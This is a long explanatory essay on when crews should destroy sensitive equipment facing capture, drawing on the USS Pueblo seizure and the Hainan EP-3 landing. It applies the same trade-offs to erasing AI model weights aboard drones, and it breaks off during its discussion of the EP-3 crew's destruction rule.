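# When to Destroy Sensitive Equipment That May Be Captured: USS Pueblo, the Hainan EP-3 and Automatic Erasure of Onboard AI Models

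## What has to be decided when sensitive equipment may be captured?

Emergency destruction means destroying secret equipment, documents or data because an adversary may be about to capture them. Military ships and aircraft have long carried cipher machines, codebooks and intelligence files into places where they could be captured, and drones and ground vehicles now carry trained artificial intelligence (AI) models there too. Whoever is responsible for the material has to decide when to start destroying it. If they start early, they act on weak evidence and may wreck working equipment over a threat that would have passed. Waiting brings better evidence but leaves less time to finish the destruction.

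Deciding when to destroy equipment is hard because good evidence of an impending capture usually arrives when little time is left. A foreign patrol boat circling at a distance is much weaker evidence than a boarding party. A useful measure is the time margin, which is the time left before capture minus the time needed for destruction. Once the margin reaches zero, any further delay leaves something undestroyed. In practice, the people aboard don't know either time well.

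Two American cases, a ship in 1968 and an aircraft in 2001, show the problem in unusual detail because investigators questioned both crews and the findings later became public.

### The ship and the aircraft

USS Pueblo was a small US Navy intelligence-collection ship with a crew of 83 under Commander Lloyd Bucher. *The Seizure of USS Pueblo (AGER-2)*, an official Navy history (Cox, 2018), describes how North Korean torpedo boats and submarine chasers penned the ship in just outside North Korean waters on 23 January 1968, fired on it and put armed men aboard. One American died of his wounds. North Korea held the rest of the crew until December and kept the ship, which is now a museum in Pyongyang. A Navy court of inquiry recommended a court-martial for Bucher, partly for failing to complete the destruction of classified material, but the Secretary of the Navy disciplined no one.

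The EP-3E is a propeller aircraft that the US Navy uses to intercept radio and radar signals. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter flew too close to one over the South China Sea and struck one of its propellers, which cut the fighter in half and killed its pilot. The American pilot, Lieutenant Shane Osborn, regained control and landed at Lingshui, a Chinese military airfield on Hainan Island. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and later returned the aircraft in pieces. That July, a team from the Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes American codes and intercepts foreign signals, reported on the losses. The report, which The Intercept published in 2017 as *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment*, found that the crew had thrown most of its cipher keys into the sea but had lost sensitive interception equipment and large volumes of technical data to China.

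### Two ways to be wrong

A false alarm occurs when someone starts destroying equipment that would not have been captured. A missed capture occurs when the adversary takes equipment before it is fully destroyed. The table shows these two errors alongside the two outcomes in which the decision proves right.

| | No capture follows | Capture follows |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed in time | False alarm: the owner loses the equipment, and with it the rest of the mission and perhaps the secure link to headquarters | The owner loses equipment that was lost anyway; the captor gets wreckage |
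| Not destroyed, or only partly | Nothing is lost, though the owner ran a risk | Missed capture: the owner loses the equipment, and the captor can study it, copy it or use it |

Destroying the equipment is worthwhile only in the right-hand column, and whoever has to decide does not yet know which column applies. Both crews had reason from past experience to expect the left-hand one. The Intercept's *Burn After Reading*, which draws on the Navy-NSA report and interviews with two of the crew, puts American reconnaissance flights in the region at about two hundred a year. Chinese pilots who intercepted them usually approached, reported what they saw to their ground controllers and went home, though some had recently become more aggressive. A crew that smashed its equipment at every approach would have ruined many missions. Pueblo's situation looked similar. Both sides in the Cold War harassed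 each other's intelligence ships fairly regularly, as Cox notes, and stayed within unwritten limits. The official assessments given to Bucher rated the threat as low. They were wrong about North Korea, but if he believed them, he had reason to treat the first North Korean ship as another case of harassment.

Destroying equipment on a false alarm can also deprive the crew of something it needs to survive the emergency. One of Pueblo's radio circuits failed during the incident, and the ship stayed in touch through a secure teletype link to a Navy station in Japan. That link depended on a cipher machine, so smashing the cipher machines early would have cut the ship off while it was still asking for help. NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* records that the crew attacked one of the two teletype cipher machines last of all, after the North Koreans had boarded, and left its chassis undamaged.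 The crew probably left it until last because it was still carrying traffic. If so, keeping the link open meant that they could no longer destroy the machine properly.

Hindsight distorts the comparison, because there is an inquiry when a crew fails to destroy equipment before capture, while a false alarm mostly leads to a repair bill. Nobody convened a court over the many reconnaissance flights on which a crew saw fighters, rightly decided against destroying its equipment and flew home. To judge the two crews fairly, we also have to consider the losses that a policy of starting destruction earlier would have caused on those flights.

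### Trigger, duration and harm

Accounts of both incidents tend not to separate three matters: the trigger (the event, order or sensor reading that starts destruction), how long destruction takes, and how much harm the material does in the captor's hands. The court of inquiry faulted Bucher for "failing to complete destruction". That could mean the order came too late or the ship had no means of carrying it out, and it doesn't establish whether the material left intact mattered.

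On Pueblo, the trigger for destruction was Bucher's order, which he gave when the North Koreans opened fire. Destruction was also slow, because the ship had no efficient means of doing it. According to Cox, the incinerator was exposed to gunfire and could not burn thick publications quickly, and the sledgehammers broke on the equipment. The NSA estimated that the crew had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the cipher equipment. They spent 15 to 20 of those minutes on one machine, the KL-47, and its four sets of rotors. The ship carried ten cipher machines in all, along with spare parts and repair manuals. An earlier order would have helped, and so would better tools, but the Navy had declined even to pay for the incinerator.

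The time needed to dispose of sensitive material also varies with circumstances, so a captain can't simply look it up. When Pueblo's sailors tried to throw material out of the portholes, they drew fire at once. The gunfire removed any doubt about North Korean intentions, but it also closed off one of the faster ways to dispose of material. Waiting for certainty therefore left the crew with less time and made each item take longer.

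The EP-3 crew had little time, but the Navy-NSA team concluded that it was enough to jettison everything sensitive. The team named poor training as the primary cause of the loss. The crew did not know what to destroy first or how, and only one of them had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. If the team was right, this lack of training mattered more than any delay in starting the destruction.

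A crew can also wait longer if it can destroy its equipment quickly. One fast method is zeroization, which the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* defines as erasing stored data or cryptographic keys by altering or deleting the contents of storage so that nobody can recover them. The EP-3E still had sixteen cipher devices aboard when it landed. The crew smashed none of them but zeroized them all, and *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment* rates that process, which overwrites the memory several times with ones and zeros, as completely effective. The crew cleared the radio's encryption device only after using it to send a last message saying that the plane had landed. Pueblo's crew could not wait that long to destroy a machine that took a quarter of an hour to break up.

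Harm depends heavily on what kind of secret the captor gets. A cipher machine has a fixed design, but it cannot read protected messages without keying material, the secret settings that are normally replaced every day. American designers assume that an enemy will eventually obtain any device they issue, so they make its security depend on the key. After the Hainan landing, the authorities replaced all but one of the exposed communications keys within 15 hours. The exception was a worldwide key for authenticating GPS signals, which had 250,000 users and took 11 days to replace. The investigators rated the cryptographic loss "low", meaning recoverable with a normal level of effort.

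The investigators rated the loss of tactical signals intelligence higher, at "medium". The computers left aboard held software for analysing foreign signals and notes on what the United States was listening for, and replacing the keys could not make these useless to China. The policy had been to protect or destroy such material, with no fallback if both failed. The investigators thought this approach belonged to a time when such capabilities were in hardware and on paper, but by 2001 they were increasingly in software.

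Considering harm separately from the other two matters also shows that some decisions were never hard. The NSA judged that Pueblo's captured machines alone posed a minimal threat to American communications. The loss of keying material for November and December 1967 was worse. Those keys were no longer in use, but anyone who had recorded messages encrypted with them could now read those messages. Navy rules required the ship to destroy each month's keys by the 15th of the following month, so both sets were overdue for destruction when North Korea attacked. The EP-3E carried nearly a month of keys that would not take effect until well after its planned return.

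Precautionary destruction means destroying sensitive material that the current mission does not need while the threat is still uncertain. Destroying this material at the first sign of trouble, or leaving it ashore, does not harm the mission. Complete destruction is the painful choice because it covers everything sensitive, including what the crew is still using.

However, estimates of harm can be badly wrong. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the NSA was not very worried about the machines lost on Pueblo because it believed the Soviet Union lacked the keys. The Soviets were getting those keys from the Walker spy ring, a group of Americans selling Navy secrets. The NSA, which built the machines, did not know this, and a captain deciding what to smash first could not have known it. This is a reason to be cautious about any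 rule that spares an item because experts consider it harmless without some other item.

### The same choice with no crew aboard

An AI model of the kind now being put into drones consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its job. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training, usually with ordinary software. Companies that want to keep their weights secret store them in guarded data centres and let customers use the model over a network.

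A drone in combat often cannot rely on a distant computer to run its AI model. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, explains that enemies can jam or exploit the link, which pushes militaries towards smaller models that run on the drone itself. It estimates that models as capable as today's best are at least one to three years from fitting aboard most drones, so the models a captor might find are likely to become more valuable. It also warns that leading AI companies may refuse to let their models run locally in combat zones, because someone could steal the weights. The engineering paper *TT-SEAL* (2026) explains that devices running models locally keep the weights in memory chips outside the processor and move them over external wiring, where a person holding the device can get at them.

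A drone's warhead evidently can't be relied on to destroy the data aboard. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya attack drone, flying without a pilot, killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), wreckage from this and other Molniya attacks on the city contained small Nvidia computers and no radio antennas. The drone had hit a wall and exploded, but Ukrainian officials said they could still read the terrain images it used to navigate and the code that determined which objects it attacked, because the module wasn't encrypted.

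Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports the opposite outcome. Russian forces took apart an American-made Hornet drone and copied its hardware, but reportedly did not get the software that makes it effective. Early press reports of what a captor failed to learn deserve some suspicion. Still, the contrast fits the Hainan investigators' view that the sensitive part of a modern system is increasingly its software.

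Stolen weights resemble the signals software on the EP-3E more than a cipher key, because the stolen copy keeps working even if the owner trains a better model. Cryptographic erasure is a partial solution. The US standards agency NIST describes it as wiping the key to encrypted data so that recovering the data becomes infeasible. A device that stores its weights encrypted needs to erase only a short key, however large the model is. That could cut the time needed for destruction to almost nothing and let the device wait much longer before starting than Pueblo's crew could.

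The last decision is what should trigger the erasure, and this is where the lack of a crew matters most. An operator can order a drone to erase itself only while the two have a communication link. CSIS (2026), a Washington research institute, reports that intercepted examples of Russia's V2U attack drone lacked the communication parts needed for operator control, so nobody could have sent them such an order. The alternative is a tamper response, in which the device erases itself when its sensors detect interference. A hard landing or a mechanic's screwdriver can set off these sensors, so a tamper response can produce false alarms, just as a nervous captain can.

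The harm from that false alarm depends on what is destroyed and where. A smashed cipher machine is gone for good, whereas the owner of an erased model normally has another copy. A truck that erases its model in its own depot needs little more than a reload, but a drone that does so in flight may lose its ability to navigate. The odds of capture also differ. Most of the American reconnaissance flights off China came home untouched, while a one-way attack drone is meant to come down on the enemy's side, where the enemy can collect whatever survives the impact.

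## Why did the Pueblo's captain not order destruction sooner, and what did the delay cost?

Commander Bucher ordered destruction about an hour and a half after a North Korean vessel first challenged Pueblo, and about an hour before armed men came aboard. Until then he had treated the encounter as harassment, as his orders, his briefings and an earlier ship's experience had all encouraged him to do. His crew destroyed little in the hour that remained. The records are detailed enough for a rough estimate of what an earlier order would have saved.

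Bucher gave the order immediately after the first salvo, at about 13:30 Korean time. That time is an estimate based on intervals that NSA investigators worked out with the crew. After the order, 10 to 15 minutes passed before anyone started on the safes that held the keying material, and the work there continued for 15 to 20 minutes until gunfire wounded several men. The North Koreans boarded about 30 minutes later, which was 55 to 65 minutes after the first shots. The ship sent its last message at 14:32, at about the moment of boarding. Most of the clock times come from the CIA's *Chronology of Action Regarding the Pueblo*, which lists the ship's radio messages in US Eastern time, 14 hours behind Korea.

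### What Bucher had been told to expect

Shortly before departure, Rear Admiral Frank Johnson, who supervised the spy-ship missions from Japan, warned Bucher not to "start a war" by provoking the North Koreans, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Pueblo Scapegoat*. Time's *The Pueblo* reports Bucher's testimony that Johnson also told him he would never need his guns and should not show "any aggressive intent" if communist vessels harassed him. The mission was rated "minimal risk", and Mobley (2015) judges in *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo and the Shootdown* that the Navy's reviewers approved this rating with little thought.

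Pueblo's sister ship, USS Banner, had sailed the same route about a year earlier, and NSA's *The TRS Program Part II* records that the North Koreans harassed Banner without impeding its work. Mobley says that they did not react at all. Cox calls Pueblo's mission the first against North Korea, which is hard to reconcile with either account. If the NSA history is right, Bucher had one direct precedent for waiting out a North Korean challenge, which was thin evidence but agreed with everything else he had heard.

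Some people in the NSA and the Navy did think the mission dangerous. In December 1967 a junior NSA analyst drafted a strident message recommending that the Navy cancel it. Mobley recounts that the analyst's superiors softened the draft, left out the word "warning" and restricted who would receive it. A Pacific Fleet staff officer, Lieutenant Commander MacKinnon, reached the same conclusion separately. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Special Bucher Pueblo* (1989) says that MacKinnon's seniors rebuffed him repeatedly, and that the Navy later refused his request to testify about it.

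Bucher did not know about the intelligence on heightened North Korean activity, or that North Korean commandos had tried to kill South Korea's president two days earlier. The softened NSA message might not have changed his mind. It said there was no evidence of North Korean vessels harassing anyone more than 12 miles from the coast, and Pueblo was more than 15 miles out.

### Ninety minutes of waiting

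Pueblo had orders to keep radio silence unless it was under surveillance. It broke that silence at 10:50 on 23 January to send two routine reports. They described a patrol craft seen on 20 January, fishing trawlers that had come close on 22 January, and 18 contacts since then. By noon, the crew had therefore had a series of recent encounters that all ended harmlessly.

At noon a North Korean patrol craft approached and asked Pueblo's nationality. Bucher raised the American flag. The patrol craft then signalled that it would open fire unless Pueblo stopped, and Pueblo answered that it was in international waters. At 12:52 Pueblo reported the encounter by message and said it intended to stay in the area if possible and otherwise withdraw to the north-east.

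Bucher could read the threat as an attempt to frighten an intelligence ship away, which was how the Soviets behaved. He later told the court of inquiry that he also thought the North Koreans might have mistaken his ship for a South Korean one and would leave when they saw their error. The U.S. Naval Institute points out that this explanation is hard to reconcile with the flag he had hoisted soon after they arrived. Harassment was harder to rule out, because a captain who only wanted to scare Pueblo off would have sent the same signal as one who meant to seize it. Bucher's plan to stay shows that he thought he was being harassed.

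Bucher's most damaging decision in this period was to put off general quarters, the alarm that sends every crew member to an emergency station. He worried that a patrol craft close by would see sailors running to their stations and might take it as a provocation. But as Cox explains, the ship's plan for emergency destruction assumed that the crew was already at general quarters, so when the order came, the men assigned to carry it out were not in place. Delaying the alarm kept the ship looking peaceful, as Johnson wanted, but it also meant that destruction would take longer.

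By 13:15 patrol craft had surrounded the ship, two MiG fighters were circling overhead, and one of the boats was preparing a boarding party. The North Koreans were now signalling "Follow my wake" and telling Pueblo that it would have a pilot aboard. Three minutes later Pueblo reported that the North Koreans planned to open fire. Nobody had yet fired at the ship, so this could still have been harassment, but harassment no longer explained the boarding party well. Bucher evaded the boarders and tried to run for the open sea, but Pueblo's top speed was 13 knots and the vessels behind it were much faster.

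Better-prepared linguists might have warned Bucher sooner. Pueblo's two Korean linguists, assigned late and badly out of practice, could not follow the rapid talk between the North Korean boats. According to Mobley, the NSA judged that qualified linguists would have understood by about 13:10, 20 minutes before the first shots, that the boats were manoeuvring to fire. This would have been stronger evidence than anything visible from the bridge, because it would have come from the North Koreans' own conversation rather than from signals they meant Pueblo to read. It is less certain that Bucher would have acted on it. By 13:18 his own crew was reporting that the North Koreans planned to fire, and he still held back the order to start destruction for roughly another ten minutes.

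NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, the agency's final report on the loss, says that the captain gave an order to "prepare for emergency destruction" fairly early in the incident, but did not order destruction to begin until there was gunfire. The preparation seems to have achieved little. Nobody had opened the safes, and their custodian was in another part of the ship.

### The hour that was left

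Bucher ordered the destruction after the first salvo made the North Koreans' intentions clear. Men in the research room, where the intelligence specialists worked, had started breaking things five or six minutes before the order reached them from the bridge. Either they acted on their own judgement or the order was slow to arrive, which is plausible because the ship had no secure line between the bridge and the research room.

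Bucher then stopped the ship. The North Koreans told him to follow them towards Wonsan, and he did so at only four knots to give his men time. At 13:45 the crew reported that they were under escort, probably to Wonsan. Bucher stopped again to gain more time, and the gunboats resumed firing with cannon and machine guns. At 14:00 the crew reported three men wounded, one of whom had lost a leg.

The second stop probably lost more time than it gained. The sailors burning keying material were on deck near the safes, and the NSA found that their work "came to a virtual halt" when the men were hit and never properly resumed. The investigators placed this about 30 minutes before the boarding, which fits the message at 14:00 and suggests that the men were hit in the second round of firing. Fireman Duane Hodges, one of the sailors most active in burning and tearing up documents, died of his wounds.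 Almost no paper was therefore destroyed during half of the hour after Bucher's order.

The crew spent much of the other half getting organised. The ship's destruction plan assigned nobody to the safes, and the custodian did not go to them for about ten minutes. The sailors who came to help had never been allowed into the research spaces and could not tell one secret document from another. Other men tried burning paper in waste cans indoors until the smoke drove them onto the open deck. The NSA estimated the effective time spent destroying documents at 10 to 15 minutes.

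Keeping in touch with headquarters also hindered the destruction. Boxes of spare parts for two types of cipher machine sat under the position where an operator was working the teletype link to Japan, so nobody touched them. Lieutenant Steve Harris, who commanded the intelligence detachment, supervised the messages instead of the destruction. "I didn't pay any attention to the emergency destruction," he told his debriefers, according to Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025), an excerpt from Jack Cheevers's history of the affair. Harris worried that something unauthorised would go out on a circuit that senior officers were reading.

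An operator in Japan had suggested over the link that fighter-bombers might be coming to the rescue. Bucher gave this as a reason for not scuttling the ship, because trying to sink it would have left it drifting without power when the planes arrived. No aircraft took off from Okinawa until 16:11, more than an hour and a half after the boarding.

At 14:18 Pueblo's crew reported that they had destroyed almost everything, but that the job was incomplete and some things would be compromised. The claim that almost everything had been destroyed was badly wrong. Bucher had been getting assurances that the work was going well and could not check them. He lacked clearance to know what the research room held, so he could not judge how much remained. In the last message, at 14:32, the crew said that the ship was going off the air and that they were destroying its equipment.

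### Was the order late?

Bucher gave the order between ten minutes and an hour and a half late, depending on which event should have triggered it. The table lists the main candidates and the time each would have added before the first shots.

| Possible trigger | Time | Time gained | What still suggested harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol craft asks Pueblo's nationality | 12:00 | About 90 minutes | A routine question from one vessel |
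| Patrol craft threatens to fire | Between 12:00 and 12:52 | About 40 to 90 minutes | A bluff would have sounded the same |
| Qualified linguists overhear the boats preparing to fire | About 13:10 | 20 minutes | Very little |
| Boats surround the ship and prepare a boarding party | By 13:15 | About 15 minutes | Nobody had fired at the ship |
| Pueblo reports a plan to open fire | 13:18 | About 12 minutes | The earlier threat had come to nothing |

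The value of those minutes depends on how fast the crew could destroy material. In the 15 to 20 minutes before gunfire stopped them, the men at the safes destroyed about two and a half of the ship's 36 books of key cards, the punched cards that set one type of cipher machine each day. That is one book every six to eight minutes, though they could have worked through the cards faster if they had not also been destroying message pads and key lists. At the rate they managed, all 36 books would have taken around four hours, and an extra 20 minutes would have been enough for about three more.

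The cipher machines took even longer to destroy. The crew spent 15 to 20 minutes on one of them, the KL-47. At that rate, smashing all ten one after another would have taken between two and a half and nearly three and a half hours, and only two and a half hours passed between the first challenge and the boarding. Several men worked at once, which helped, but the cipher room was too cramped to swing a sledgehammer or an axe properly, so they had to switch to smaller tools.

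An order at noon would have given the crew more time with their sledgehammers and fire axes, but that might not have helped much. NSA investigators later used the same kinds of tools on similar machines, hitting them as hard and as often as the crew had described. Station HYPO reports that the circuit boards largely withstood the blows, and that the testers could reassemble some of the smashed components in as little as thirty minutes. In the Pueblo's research room, blows to the front panels of the radio receivers jammed the receivers in their racks, so the men could no longer pull them out to reach the parts inside.

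Paper was different, because an order at noon would probably have kept a large part of the documents, and perhaps most of the keying material, from being captured. Before the shooting began, sailors could have used the incinerator on deck, burned documents in the open air and thrown bags over the side. Once it began, doing any of these meant standing in the line of fire. According to Station HYPO, nobody used the ship's two shredders, which were slow but would have destroyed some documents in the ninety minutes before the shooting.

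Starting destruction that early would also have ended the mission because one vessel had asked a question, on a coast where Banner had been treated the same way and left unharmed. Bucher could hardly have justified that at the time. By 13:15 the case for starting was strong, and waiting for gunfire looks like a mistake even given what he knew. Starting then would have given the crew about 15 more minutes, roughly as long as they spent effectively destroying documents in the whole incident. So the delay he can fairly be blamed for perhaps halved the amount they burned, though at that rate the full stock would have taken them hours.

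The size of that stock mattered more than the timing. Pueblo was supposed to carry six books of key cards and had 36. At the crew's pace, destroying six would have taken 36 to 48 minutes. Four of the ten cipher machines, the KG-14s, had no keys aboard and could not receive the broadcast they were built for, yet men spent part of the emergency smashing them. The ship also held paper copies of about 8,000 intelligence messages from the fleet broadcast, many of them about Vietnam and irrelevant to its mission.

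All of this surplus was suitable for precautionary destruction, because Bucher could have had it burned or broken at the noon challenge, or on any day of the patrol, and still carried on with his work if the patrol craft had left. Some of it was still aboard because of bad luck and neglect. The Navy had posted Pueblo a list authorising the destruction of its old keys, but the Post Office returned it undelivered. The rules required the custodian to destroy the keys anyway, and he did not. The NSA concluded that the damage to American cryptography would have been "negligible" if the ship had carried only what it was authorised to carry and its crew had been drilled. It did not include an earlier destruction order among those conditions. Its conclusion covers only codes and cipher machines, not the hundreds of intelligence documents in the research spaces.

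### The bags kept for deep water

The sailors also delayed throwing classified material overboard after they had bagged it. They packed almost everything from the detachment's office, and some of the material from the research room, into weighted bags, then used laundry bags and mattress covers when those ran out. According to Station HYPO, they meant to wait until the fleeing ship crossed the 100-fathom curve, where the sea reaches a depth of 600 feet (about 180 metres). Navy regulations prohibited dumping classified material in shallower water, presumably because divers could recover it there.

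Pueblo never reached that line. According to NSA, only one bag went over the side. The North Koreans took the rest from the ship, including two purpose-made jettison bags that the custodian had filled from the safes and left on the deck.

The rule to wait for deep water was reasonable for a ship that was free to move. But once Pueblo was under escort towards Wonsan, every mile took it closer to the captor's harbour, and waiting meant that the North Koreans would get the bags. They might also have recovered bags thrown into shallow water. They retrieved the one bag that did go overboard, and the CIA reported in August 1968 that their divers had recovered equipment from the seabed. Still, some of the material might have escaped them or spoiled. In the radio room, men tied three current codebooks to a toolbox and threw it overboard without waiting for the right depth. A year later, those three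 were the only documents that the NSA could positively list as destroyed.

### What was lost

NSA estimated that North Korea got between 50 and 80 percent of Pueblo's classified documents. The range was wide because nobody knew how much of the torn paper the captors could piece together. Most accounts repeat the top figure, 80 percent, which the Navy had already settled on. In February 1969 a Navy officer briefing the Deputy Secretary of Defense offered 80 percent as "my quick and dirty assessment". NSA's *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment* says the Defense Secretary and his deputy responded that the estimate was NSA's job.

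The NSA report estimated that the crew disabled only about 5 percent of the eavesdropping equipment, most of which was not secret on its own. The corresponding figure, that 95 percent of the equipment survived, is often quoted as if it were about cipher machines. Mobley applies it to "cryptologic equipment", which can cover both cipher machines and eavesdropping receivers. The agency gave no percentage for the cipher machines, but it thought it highly probable that the North Koreans could assemble at least one working machine for three of the four types from the captured boards and spare parts.

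The investigators identified two books of key cards, and probably part of a third, as destroyed. The crew could not say which items they had burned, so the NSA treated all of the keys as compromised. A crew that had practiced destruction and worked from a checklist would have reduced this uncertainty, even if it had destroyed no more material.

An early NSA estimate, *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise of Technical or Personnel of the Pueblo*, inferred from the ship's optimistic messages that the crew had destroyed most of its keys and perhaps all of them. Officials also presumed that the keys for November and December 1967 had been destroyed on schedule, so nobody reviewed the messages those keys protected until the crew came home eleven months later and said otherwise.

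NSA called the exposure of American eavesdropping methods unprecedented. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that the agency's analysts found no sign in 1969 that North Vietnam had gained a battlefield advantage, and says that no evidence of harm has surfaced since. That second claim is too generous, because the State Department's *Editorial Note* observes that the full extent of the loss became clear only in 1985, when the Walker spy ring, which had been supplying the Soviet Union with encryption keys, was discovered.

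### The court of inquiry

Five admirals opened the Navy's inquiry in Coronado, California, on 20 January 1969 and heard eight weeks of testimony. They recommended that Bucher face a court-martial on five charges, none of which was for ordering the destruction too late. Three concerned the surrender: letting the North Koreans take a ship he could still have defended, not acting quickly and forcefully to protect it, and obeying their orders to sail into port. The other two were for failing to complete the destruction of classified material, so that it fell into North Korean hands, and failing to make sure before sailing that his crew was organised and trained to destroy it.

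Bucher defended the surrender by saying that he had no power to resist. His two machine guns often jammed, had no shields and were under frozen covers, and he believed that the North Koreans would kill anyone who tried to man them. The North Koreans also had cannon that could sink the ship from a distance. Cox estimates that scuttling the ship would have taken about two hours and put the crew into near-freezing water, which was shallow enough that divers could still have salvaged the secret material.

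His case was stronger on destruction. He had asked the Navy in writing for a system that could destroy the equipment quickly, and the Navy had refused because of the cost. He had looked for dynamite before leaving Japan and found none. The incinerator was aboard only because he had bought it with $1,300 from the crew's recreation fund. He also told the court that he had never grasped how much secret material there was, but this counts partly against him, since he would have found out if he had held a drill. Station HYPO quotes the NSA's criticism that, after failing to get better equipment, he did not ensure that "his men knew what to do in an emergency".

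The admirals were less united than their report suggested. According to Cox, they first voted three to two for courts-martial, and the two dissenters then went along with the majority. They also recommended a court-martial for Harris over the lack of training and the incomplete destruction. For Admiral Johnson and Captain Everett Gladding, the head of the Naval Security Group in the Pacific, they recommended letters of reprimand. Papers Past's *Bucher Trial Quashed* reported at the time that part of the case against Johnson was his failure to check the ship's procedures for destroying documents.

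Neither the Chief of Naval Operations nor the commander of the Pacific Fleet, Admiral John Hyland, accepted the recommendation to try Bucher and Harris. Hyland proposed letters of reprimand instead, though in his endorsement he called Bucher's decision not to fight "unforgivable". The Navy Secretary, John Chafee, then dropped every case, saying that the crew had "suffered enough" and that the consequences of the Navy's miscalculations "must in fairness be borne by all". A few weeks earlier, in April 1969, Congress had resolved that no manned ship or aircraft should go into danger to gather intelligence without adequate protection against attack or capture.

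## How did the decision to land on Hainan affect what was destroyed?

The EP-3 crew began destroying secret material within minutes of the collision, and their main problem was a mistaken belief rather than a late order. Most of them thought the aircraft was about to come down in the sea, where any secrets left aboard would sink with it. The pilot had decided to land at a Chinese air base, but the news did not reach the people looking after the most sensitive computers.

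The times below are in GMT, eight hours behind Hainan. They come from the joint U.S. Navy and NSA assessment, which drew on two rounds of interviews with all 24 crew members.

| Time | Event | Minutes from collision |
|---|---|---|
| 00:55 | The crew sees two Chinese fighters | 10 before |
| 01:02 | One fighter begins the first of three close approaches | 3 before |
| 01:05 | Collision | 0 |
| 01:13 | The crew sends a mayday by secure satellite radio | 8 after |
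| 01:34 | The aircraft lands at Lingshui | 29 after |
| 01:41 | The crew reports the landing by secure radio | 36 after |
| About 02:00 | The crew leaves the aircraft | 55 after |

The crew had no good reason to start destruction earlier. On the first approach the fighter came within ten feet, but a Chinese pilot had come that close to an American aircraft before without hitting it. Starting then would have gained three minutes. The United States had complained to Beijing about these approaches in December 2000, but nobody had given the aircrews new instructions for dealing with them.

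### Bail out, ditch or land

Lieutenant Osborn was both pilot and mission commander, so he had to choose where to come down and had final responsibility for the destruction. The collision rolled the aircraft almost upside down, and it fell more than 8,000 feet before he regained partial control. During the dive he told the crew to prepare to bail out. Once he had partial control but was still losing height, he told them over the loudspeakers to prepare to ditch in the water and to begin emergency destruction. He chose to land only when the aircraft could hold its height at about 8,000 feet.

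To bail out, the crew would have had to parachute into the sea about 70 nautical miles from Hainan, and the investigators considered their chances of survival uncertain. In Frontline's *Interviews*, recorded in autumn 2001, Osborn said he had known he would not get out himself. The others kept their parachutes on so that some might escape if the aircraft broke up.

Ditching looked worse. A pilot normally touches down on water as slowly as possible, using the flaps, the wing panels that let an aircraft fly at low speed. Osborn had no flaps and no working airspeed indicator, and he told The Intercept that the aircraft was 30,000 pounds too heavy for a normal landing. He believed that ditching "would have killed us all". The investigators thought the aircraft was unlikely to survive it, while Station HYPO's *Lt. Shane Osborn* says only that it was likely to cost lives. Osborn may have overstated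 the danger, since the crew of a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft survived ditching without flaps in 1995. But the Nimrod was a different aircraft with different damage, and Osborn had no way to test his estimate.

Landing was also risky. In The Aviationist's *The Hainan Island Incident* (2026), the third pilot, Jeff Vignery, recalls that two of the four engines were shut down and that their propellers would not turn edge-on to the wind to reduce drag. A radio antenna had wrapped around the elevator, the tail surface that controls pitch, and Osborn had to work out his airspeed from GPS. His medal citation, in the Distinguished Flying Cross Society's *Shane J. Osborn*, mentions only one lost engine but adds that he had no altitude readings. The investigators agreed that he needed to land as soon as possible, before the damage got worse, and Lingshui was the nearest airfield.

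His squadron's emergency destruction plan also put the crew's safety first. This meant he was not supposed to accept a much higher risk of killing people in order to sink the equipment, though the plan contained no instruction to land in China.

### The critics of the landing

Some veterans thought Osborn should have accepted that risk, and their criticism resurfaced in 2014, when he was running for the US Senate. Washington Examiner's *Osborn Senate Campaign Misrepresented Memo About Military Record* quotes an Omaha World-Herald report that some of them wanted him to ditch the plane even if it killed him and much of his crew. Danny Mason, a retired Navy captain, cited a "standing order" to put an aircraft in the water if it could not get back to its carrier.

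Mason's order is weak evidence about what Osborn should have done. Mason had flown the EA-6B Prowler, a carrier jet with ejection seats for its four crew members. The land-based EP-3 had no ejection seats, so ditching it meant riding it into the water. The investigators also found no written policy on where reconnaissance crews in the Pacific could divert in an emergency, or whether they should destroy the aircraft if they did.

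Osborn dismissed the criticism as "armchair quarterbacking". His campaign also handed out a memo on Navy letterhead saying that the aircraft had been authorised to land on Hainan. A friend of Osborn's at the Pentagon had written the memo as a favour, without the Navy's approval, so it should carry no weight in his defence.

Captain Jan van Tol, another retired Navy officer, raised a better alternative: landing in Vietnam. It was about 180 miles from the collision, or 40 to 45 minutes away at the 240 knots the crew reported in its mayday. Landing there would have kept the aircraft out of Chinese hands and given the crew roughly twice as long to destroy equipment, but the badly damaged aircraft would have had to stay in the air for that extra time. Osborn thought its condition made Vietnam the less attractive choice. Van Tol later told The Intercept that he hesitated to question the judgement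 of the pilot on the scene, though he still thought Vietnam would have been better. Osborn's choice seems the more reasonable one, because one engine was wrecked and the rest of the damage was unknown.

### A rule that depended on where the aircraft came down

The squadron's plan required the crew to destroy classified material before landing in hostile territory or ditching in less than 6,000 feet (about 1,800 metres) of water. If they expected to ditch in deeper water, they were to let the material sink with the aircraft, presumably because it would be hard to salvage from that depth. This exception also spared the crew from having to destroy equipment in the last minutes before they hit the water.

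The rule was hard to apply because the right action depended on a prediction that could change in flight. If the crew stowed material for a deep-water ditching and the pilot then found he could reach an airfield, someone had to tell them to get it out again. The table shows what could happen to a laptop or a bag of documents while the aircraft was over deep water.

| | Aircraft ditches in deep water | Aircraft lands in China |
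|---|---|---|
| Crew throws it out | It lies on the seabed | It lies on the seabed |
| Crew stows it | It lies on the seabed in the wreck | China gets it |

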